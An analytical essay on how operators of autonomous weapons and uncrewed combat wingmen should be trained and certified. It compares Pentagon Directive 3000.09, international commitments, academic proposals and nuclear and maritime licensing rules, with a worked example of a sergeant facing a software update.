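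Both arguments are sound because they concern different skills. A common architecture probably helps pilots give orders, but it helps them much less in predicting what the aircraft will do next, and intervention depends mainly on prediction. It would therefore make sense to qualify pilots on the mission software and its version as well as on the airframe. There is no public scale for versions of combat autonomy like civil aviation's difference levels.

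Frequent software updates would make it difficult for pilots to become familiar with their uncrewed wingmen. Jensen hopes eventually to fly, criticise the software and return the next day to an improved version. Kendall recalls a similar cycle when he flew in an F-16 modified with AI, whose testers ran a million simulations overnight to adjust the software for the next flight. If a squadron updated its software every day, a pilot who flew three times a week would fly with a different version each time. Before each flight, pilots would need a short demonstration of the situations in which the new version behaves differently.

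The Air Force will pay a supplier's full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs and reflects their feedback. Pilots could use that influence to demand updates that preserve the behaviour they rely on. But they might also reward software that seldom surprises them, even when a surprising move would have been better.

Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing first developed for the Royal Australian Air Force, flew with an American F-15EX in Valiant Shield 26, a large Pacific exercise, before the US uncrewed aircraft had joined an exercise of that size. The experimental unit was involved, although the MQ-28 is not officially part of the US programme. The unit's operators are therefore well placed to show whether experience with one uncrewed wingman helps or misleads people working with another, but no such comparison appears to be public. Allies will face the same question,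 since Dutch personnel attended the Creech exercise and their government is working with the US on software that does not depend on a particular aircraft.

### When a surprise is not a fault

In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot describes overriding the autonomy in flight. On its first live flight in one of these aircraft, the core software had to hold a set speed and altitude inside a defined area and choose which way to turn. The pilot judged one of its turns inappropriate and sent the aircraft to a planned heading to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision.

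The pilot, like Wood, compares the job to handling a dog, but draws the less common conclusion that operators should not stop the aircraft every time it surprises them. Procedures for ordinary aircraft treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. An autonomous wingman, however, may find a good solution that its supervisor did not foresee, and operators who stop every surprise would lose much of its value. Air Combat Command, which prepares US fighter units, has drafted three volumes of flying manuals for CCAs. According to the pilot, who reviewed them, no guidance yet teaches operators to judge whether a surprising action is a good solution or a malfunction.

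The article proposes an "agent manual" that would apply across airframes. The manual would rate each task by how hard it is for the software, state the risk as a probability and take into account how much attention the operator can spare. The ratings might contradict a pilot's instincts. For example, a program trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a bombing mission than to supporting troops in an area of another shape. Operators would compare the day's conditions with those in the software's training. DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* similarly proposes a tool that ranks the condition of an aircraft's data so that commanders know what risk they are accepting.

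Such a manual would help pilots decide how much evidence to require before stepping in. In the test flight, an override had almost no downside and a wrong turn could have caused a collision, so stepping in was sensible even if the turn was harmless. In combat, calling a wingman back might expose the pilot to a missile. Pilots would still need to practice with the software itself to learn what a bad surprise looks like, and the published probabilities would need checking after every significant update.

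### Syllabus, qualification and simulators

The Air Force does not appear to have published a syllabus or qualification standard for pilots who will direct CCAs. The three draft volumes may contain both, since the Air Force's manuals for an aircraft usually cover crew training, evaluation and operating procedures. Jensen has described early work on "autonomous fighter squadrons", including on whether people in existing specialties can run them or some jobs need new training courses.

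The briefing slides suggest that some officials see the present system as an obstacle. The slides appear to list AF Form 8, the certificate that records an aircrew member's qualification, among old habits to overcome, along with separate training systems for each aircraft. There is a case for this, because a certificate tied to one airframe fits poorly when several people share control and the software can move between aircraft. But if the Air Force loosens that tie without testing people on the software, it will have no check on whether they know the machine they are controlling.

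An easy interface could make such a test seem unnecessary. Officials on Cantwell's panel wanted controlling a CCA to feel like using a smartphone instead of learning a new aircraft manual. But people can learn a system's controls without understanding its limits well, as in the AAA Foundation's cruise-control study.

Simulators will probably provide most of the practice. Kendall considers them the best tool for learning to use the aircraft because pilots can fight many more battles in them. Cropsey wants crews to make their mistakes in simulators before risking lives, and wants the virtual world to work as an extension of the real one. To make pilots familiar with the aircraft, a simulator would have to run the same version of the mission software and reproduce the faults found in flight.

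The Army's experience suggests that buying the equipment and putting it in the same units is not enough. It put Apache attack helicopters and Shadow drones in the same squadrons but abandoned the effort in 2025 after ten years. Steckler, who served in one of these squadrons, blames a culture that treated drones as accessories and leaders who underestimated how hard it would be for helicopter and drone platoons to fight together (*Army Aviation's Wasted Decade*, 2026).

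The Air Force has avoided part of this mistake by giving a dedicated unit time to experiment. But that unit is unusual, because its members work beside the developers and can ask them why an aircraft turned left. If they did well at Emerald Flag, that would be weak evidence of how a pilot in an ordinary squadron would do after a short course.

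## What military and civil rules require of an operator

The US Air Force has not published a qualification standard for pilots who will direct uncrewed wingmen, but Pentagon policy already requires the service to certify their training. The usefulness of that certification depends on what it covers. A rule can require general competence, such as understanding the law of war or how automation tends to fail, or knowledge of the particular system. It can also require operators to show that they can intervene when that system goes wrong, which is harder to arrange but tests the skill directly.

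### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version and sets US policy on weapons that carry out some or all of an attack by themselves. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

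The armed services have two duties that come close to a qualification rule. They must "certify that operators have been trained in system capabilities" as well as in the doctrine and tactics for using the weapon. They must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes.

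These duties require knowledge of the particular system. If the Army had followed such a rule before 2003, it would have had to teach Patriot crews about the misclassifications it already knew of. But a service certifies that it has trained its operators, not that they can do the job. The directive sets no minimum hours, no test with unannounced faults and no expiry date. A service may add these, but it could also satisfy the wording with a course that every student completes.

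Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. For the second approval, the officials verify that the interface, doctrine and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. This comes closer to testing intervention, but it tests these elements together, so a demonstration by one well-prepared crew could count for every later crew.

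The weapons most like Patriot, supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, are exempt from this senior review as long as they target equipment. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, and these would probably include the Air Force's uncrewed wingmen while a pilot approves each shot. The services' training duties still apply in both cases, but nobody outside the service has to check the result. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when a military need is urgent.

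The directive covers changes to the machine more thoroughly than changes in what its operators need to know. A weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions or surroundings take it well outside what officials approved. After smaller changes, testers check that critical safety features still work and look for new operating states. The directive does not require a similar step for the operator's certificate. The officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour, but a correction can also change the errors that operators have learned to expect, as updates did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

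### Changes in US policy in 2026

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

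Just Security points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. US diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. That is a fair reason for flexibility, but nobody can derive a training standard from a phrase this vague.

The article gives another reason for concern about operators' certificates. Some weapons could attack without human approval, and only policy and procedure require that approval. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out an entire mission, but its operator still makes the final decision to attack. If a commander relaxed that procedure, the operator's job would change even though the screen and aircraft stayed the same. Patriot crews faced a similar change when they switched to automatic mode.

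The White House memorandum also orders an AI curriculum for national security personnel, covering how to use AI within the rules and what the most advanced systems can and cannot do. The curriculum should raise general competence, but someone could complete it without seeing the system they will supervise. The memorandum calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Engineers can build in that ability without anyone checking whether a particular operator can use it.

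A draft defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June, has a similar gap. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would write the directive's review process into law and require weapons to have a means of intervention, a fail-safe for manual control and adequate monitoring data for their controllers. None of the provisions described there would test operators. But the bill would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and instructors could base exercises on the faults other units had encountered.

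Supervision may become a larger part of military work. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine revised by the Pentagon in April 2026 and reviewed by Bloomberg anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says that people currently initiate actions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Even so, the doctrine points towards more jobs like that of a crew monitoring a Patriot system in automatic mode.

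### International commitments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states commit to training the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgments that suit the context. The training should also reduce the risk of automation bias.

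One strength of the declaration is that it includes the people who approve a system's use. But it is not legally binding, each government decides for itself what counts as sufficient understanding of the system, and the declaration does not call for anyone to demonstrate that understanding.

UN negotiators have worked on similar language under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023, its group of government experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the time and area in which it operates. They also agreed that states should give operators appropriate training and instructions. The group then began working on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revises between meetings. Versions from 2024 and 2025 called for human judgment and control appropriate to the context.

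The group's mandate gave it until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to finish. It works by consensus, so one government can block a text. In July, Just Security reported that governments still disagreed even about how to define these weapons. A treaty based on the 2025 drafts would probably commit governments to training operators, but it would let each government decide whether a lecture is enough or operators must pass a test.

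### Training as one part of control

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed a treaty with a separate section on training. They argue that human control over a weapon has to stop malfunctions from harming civilians, keep someone accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives to a moral agent. Training and design must make the operator's involvement good enough to meet these requirements.

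In their account, training should cover both the known and likely limits of the system, such as unpredictable interactions with an enemy's autonomous machines. Designers should show the operator, in an understandable form, the information behind a decision and the reasons for what the system is about to do. These requirements depend on each other. An operator trained to doubt the system's labels can do little if the screen shows only the labels, and needs to have learned which readings matter to use a more detailed display.

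Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that someone must still have the power to decide, so training and design are not a "panacea". By default, they would have a person choose every target, perhaps from a list that a program suggests. They would let a program select the target and a person approve it in limited cases, such as attacks on objectives that people had already chosen during planning. A human veto alone might be enough for systems that protect occupied sites or vehicles against incoming shells and missiles. They reject weapons that attack without further human involvement, and they would demand more human control over weapons that learn or move in swarms.

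This scheme relaxes control where the operator's skill matters most. An operator who has only a veto, and perhaps seconds to use it, has to know the system better than one who picks each target without time pressure. Yet the proposed section on training would only oblige states to make users aware of the system's limits. Bahner and colleagues' experiment suggests that a warning protects people much less than experiencing a failure does, so awareness is a weak standard for operators who have only a veto.

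Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise that defensive systems may act too fast for explanations. For these systems, they suggest using colours to show how closely an incoming object resembles known projectiles. Such a display might have made the Patriot crew hesitate before firing on the Tornado, but only if the computer had found a poor match.

McFarland's *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, a summary of a 2022 law article, distinguishes direct control, such as aiming and pulling a trigger, from the wider measures that states take to keep force lawful. These include weapons reviews, rules of engagement, target vetting and training. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, does not prescribe a particular amount of direct intervention, and in practice it often allows attacks with very little. For example, operators cannot steer some missiles after launch.

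The people responsible for an attack must still be able to meet their own legal obligations. McFarland argues that they need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and enough influence over what the weapon does, to meet them. He treats supervision as risk management, in which the supervisor watches for and responds to developments that make a violation unacceptably likely, including software failing in situations its developers had not prepared it for.

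On this view, how much an operator needs to know depends on how much risk the other measures leave. A torpedo sent against a warship in an empty sea may need little supervision, whereas an air defence battery near an airline route needs a great deal. An organisation could misuse this view by citing its reviews and courses to excuse a supervisor who cannot do anything useful. McFarland's own criterion rules out that excuse because it is based on what the responsible person can do in practice, and a supervisor who cannot recognise a growing risk cannot manage it. But he does not say how anyone would check what a supervisor can do.

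### Deciding in advance

Sometimes a weapon acts too fast for a supervisor to follow, or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive. For such cases, Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that a commander make the important decisions beforehand and record them in an "advance control directive". The directive is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide.

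Before signing, the commander would work with the system in development, training, exercises and simulation. A simulator could slow down a fast engagement so the commander could examine each decision, or compress weeks of an undersea patrol into an afternoon. The resulting document would describe the machine and its vulnerabilities, the missions and conditions it covers, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also cover safety procedures and the records the machine must keep for later review.

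Devitt wants commanders to know how an autonomous system reasons, which manoeuvres it can perform and what makes it halt, and to be able to reason about probabilities and complicated hypothetical situations. Instructors would assess these skills in training and after operations, and Devitt suggests that suitable tests could provide benchmarks. Each country would decide how much training to require. More senior commanders would need only a summary of the main decision points.

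The proposal is stricter than the tracing condition, which can be met if someone is in a position to understand the system. The proposal requires a named person to have studied the system and to accept responsibility in writing. Devitt also argues that a commander cannot bear full moral responsibility if others supplied only part of the relevant information. A developer who did not disclose a known fault would therefore undermine the directive, however carefully the commander had prepared.

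Devitt acknowledges that medical experience gives reasons for caution. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but there is much evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illnesses develop in ways that earlier conversations did not cover, and a battlefield is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a limited set of actions, and that it will not change its mind about the agreement. That helps if testers can establish the limits, but less so with a learning system that follows its instructions but misidentifies what it sees.

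An advance directive also moves the intervention earlier, to when the operator can refuse or narrow the mission. Devitt intends it for periods when nobody can communicate with the machine or step in. A good directive is therefore weak evidence that its author could catch an error in real time. The directive would also need revising after each significant update.

### Nuclear plants and remote-controlled ships

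The rules for American nuclear plants come much closer to testing whether an operator can intervene. Anyone who operates a power reactor's controls needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and each licence names the facility it covers. Under the NRC's Part 55 rules as they stood in 2025, applicants had to pass a written examination and an operating test. The licence lasted six years, but its holder had to stay in a requalification programme and take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination about every two years. Operators also had to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. Those who fell short needed 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning to the job.

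Examiners run much of the operating test on a simulator that reproduces the plant's responses to the operator in normal conditions and accidents. They introduce faults and watch what the crew does. The requalification programme must also keep operators informed of changes to the plant's design and procedures.

Operators trained on a less faithful simulator may be unprepared for a real emergency, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. The reactor was losing coolant, but an instrument showed a rising water level, and the operators cut back the emergency water supply because they feared there was too much. The presidential commission that investigated found that their simulator could not reproduce a rising level together with falling pressure; the operators, though licensed, had never practised with that combination.

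Under STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training, a captain's certificate can cover many ships, but the shipping company must familiarise the captain with each ship's equipment and emergency procedures. STCW applies to people serving on board, so it leaves open what someone controlling a ship from shore must know.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous ships. In 2025 it planned to adopt a voluntary version in 2026 and bring a mandatory one into force in 2032. An IMO working group agreed that every such ship should have a human master, who need not be on board but should have the means to intervene when necessary. The classification society DNV published a competence standard and a recommended certification scheme for remote operators in 2021. However, shipping has no equivalent of the annual test that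 nuclear operators take on a named facility.

Remote work also makes it harder to get to know each ship. A remote operator doesn't feel how the vessel turns and stops, as a captain on board does, and could use the same console for several vessels that handle differently. Devitt describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that travels by itself but switches to remote operation when it needs human help to avoid a collision. Its operator therefore takes over at a difficult moment, perhaps after a long time without steering, so a useful test would include sudden takeovers.

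The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover a missile crew.

### One sergeant under nine standards

Suppose a sergeant has supervised an air defence battery for three years. She took the army's course on version 4 of the battery's software and handled simulated failures of that version well. Last month her unit installed version 5, which classifies low-flying aircraft differently. She has read a two-page summary of the change and passed a short quiz, but has not practised with the new version. Assume also that a regulator applied the approach of the civil rules to her battery.

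| Standard | What it would ask of her | Does she qualify on version 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Certified training in the system's capabilities and limits | Yes, if her service accepts the summary as sufficient |
| Political declaration | Enough understanding to make sound judgments | Yes, if her government thinks so |
| UN drafts to 2025 | Appropriate training | Probably |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Awareness of the system's limits, and a display she can interpret | Perhaps, if the summary covers the new errors |
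| McFarland | Practical ability to notice and reduce legal risks | Only if she can recognise the new errors in time |
| Devitt | Extensive work with the system before authorising its use | Not yet |
| Nuclear licence | Regular tests on a simulator of her own battery | Yes, until her next test |
| Ship's officer | A general certificate and familiarisation | Yes, once her employer has familiarised her |
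| EU AI Act | Competence, training and authority | Not applicable to a military system |

Several of these standards would let her supervise version 5 although nobody has seen her catch one of its errors. The nuclear licence is perhaps the most surprising case, because it is the strictest about faults and the facility, yet a change to the plant does not by itself cancel it. The operator has to learn about the change but may not be tested on it for months. An annual cycle suits a reactor, whose controls change slowly, much better than software that changes every month.

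The results would differ if the army moved her to another type of battery. A licence like the one nuclear operators hold would not cover the new system, and Directive 3000.09 would require her service to train her on it. A ship's officer making a similar move could often keep the same certificate and repeat familiarisation. General rules are therefore the most permissive when people change machines, but even under the nuclear rule, the response can be slow when an operator's existing machine is changed.

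### The case for certifying people on each system

Students who had learned to doubt the life-support system's alarm still trusted its diagnosis. Learning about one fault did not make them wary of others, so experience with one machine is unlikely to be a safe substitute for experience with another. Certifying operators separately on each system would give a commander a clear reason to keep an untested crew away from a new one. It would also let an examiner observe what McFarland calls "practical ability", provided the test included odd but harmless behaviour as well as faults.

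Such tests would also help show whether the job can be done. If experienced, well-trained people kept failing a fair test, probably nobody could supervise the machine as designed. The service would then have to repair it, restrict it or stop counting its operator as a safeguard. Under Directive 3000.09, a service can certify that everyone attended the course without discovering such a problem. Test results would also make it harder to blame one operator after an accident for failing at something that most operators could not do.

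### Cost, secrecy and constant updates

Good tests need simulators, examiners and people who can invent realistic faults, but the Pentagon is short of staff even for more basic checks. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but the unfilled posts alone suggest that a large new certification system would struggle.

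The Senate bill would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The nuclear industry can afford its approach partly because the United States has fewer than 100 power reactors, which stay in one place for decades. An army with many kinds of cheap drones could not build an exact simulator and hire examiners for each. It could reasonably reserve full certification for weapons whose errors might kill many people, and use shorter practical checks for the rest.

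Secrecy is a weaker objection. A military cannot publish the faults it stages, because an enemy could exploit them, and a company may want to protect its software, but examiners with security clearances can run a test without publishing it. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that a Pentagon instruction issued in September 2026 requires contracts to secure enough intellectual property and data rights to operate, maintain and modify software over the long term. Contracts could secure the same access for training. Outsiders still could not judge whether a secret test is demanding, and allies who operate the same weapon may not learn all its faults.

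The pace of updates is the hardest problem. The same instruction directs the services to deliver software continuously through automated pipelines, with operational evaluation connected to them. Suppose that an operator works 220 days a year and needs d days to requalify after each of n updates. Requalification then takes up

n × d / 220

of the operator's working time. If d is two, an annual update takes about 1% of the year, monthly updates take 11%, and weekly updates take 47%. No unit could accept the last figure.

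But most updates may not change anything the operator relies on. If only one weekly update in ten required the two days, and the others required a half-hour demonstration, the total would be about 13 days a year, or 6%. This would resemble how aviation rates differences between aircraft.

The Pentagon has adopted a similar principle for safety reviews of counter-drone weapons. A September 2026 memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth forbids the services to repeat a review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). It also requires approving officials to reuse evidence from other services. Reusing evidence saves time for hardware, since a component that is safe in one unit is probably safe in another. Evidence of operators' familiarity cannot be reused in the same way, because one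 crew's practice does not prepare the next. The memorandum partly accounts for this by counting a delivery as successful only if operators have the training to use the system lawfully and safely.

Someone would still have to decide which updates matter to operators. Developers are poorly placed to decide alone, since a small change in the code can cause a large change in behaviour, and Boeing had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor extension. It would be better to run the old and new versions through the same scenarios and have experienced operators judge the differences. The White House memorandum says that no company should be able to materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The comparison could be made when approval is sought, and officials could then decide what operators need to practise.

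In wartime, a unit may need an update before its operators can practise with it. Hegseth's memorandum allows interim and conditional approvals for equipment, and a service could approve operators in the same way. The sergeant might at first use version 5 only in a mode that waits for her consent, then move to automatic mode after a test. During a large missile attack, that restriction could lead to deaths, so her commander might have to lift it, knowing that she had not yet practised with the new version.
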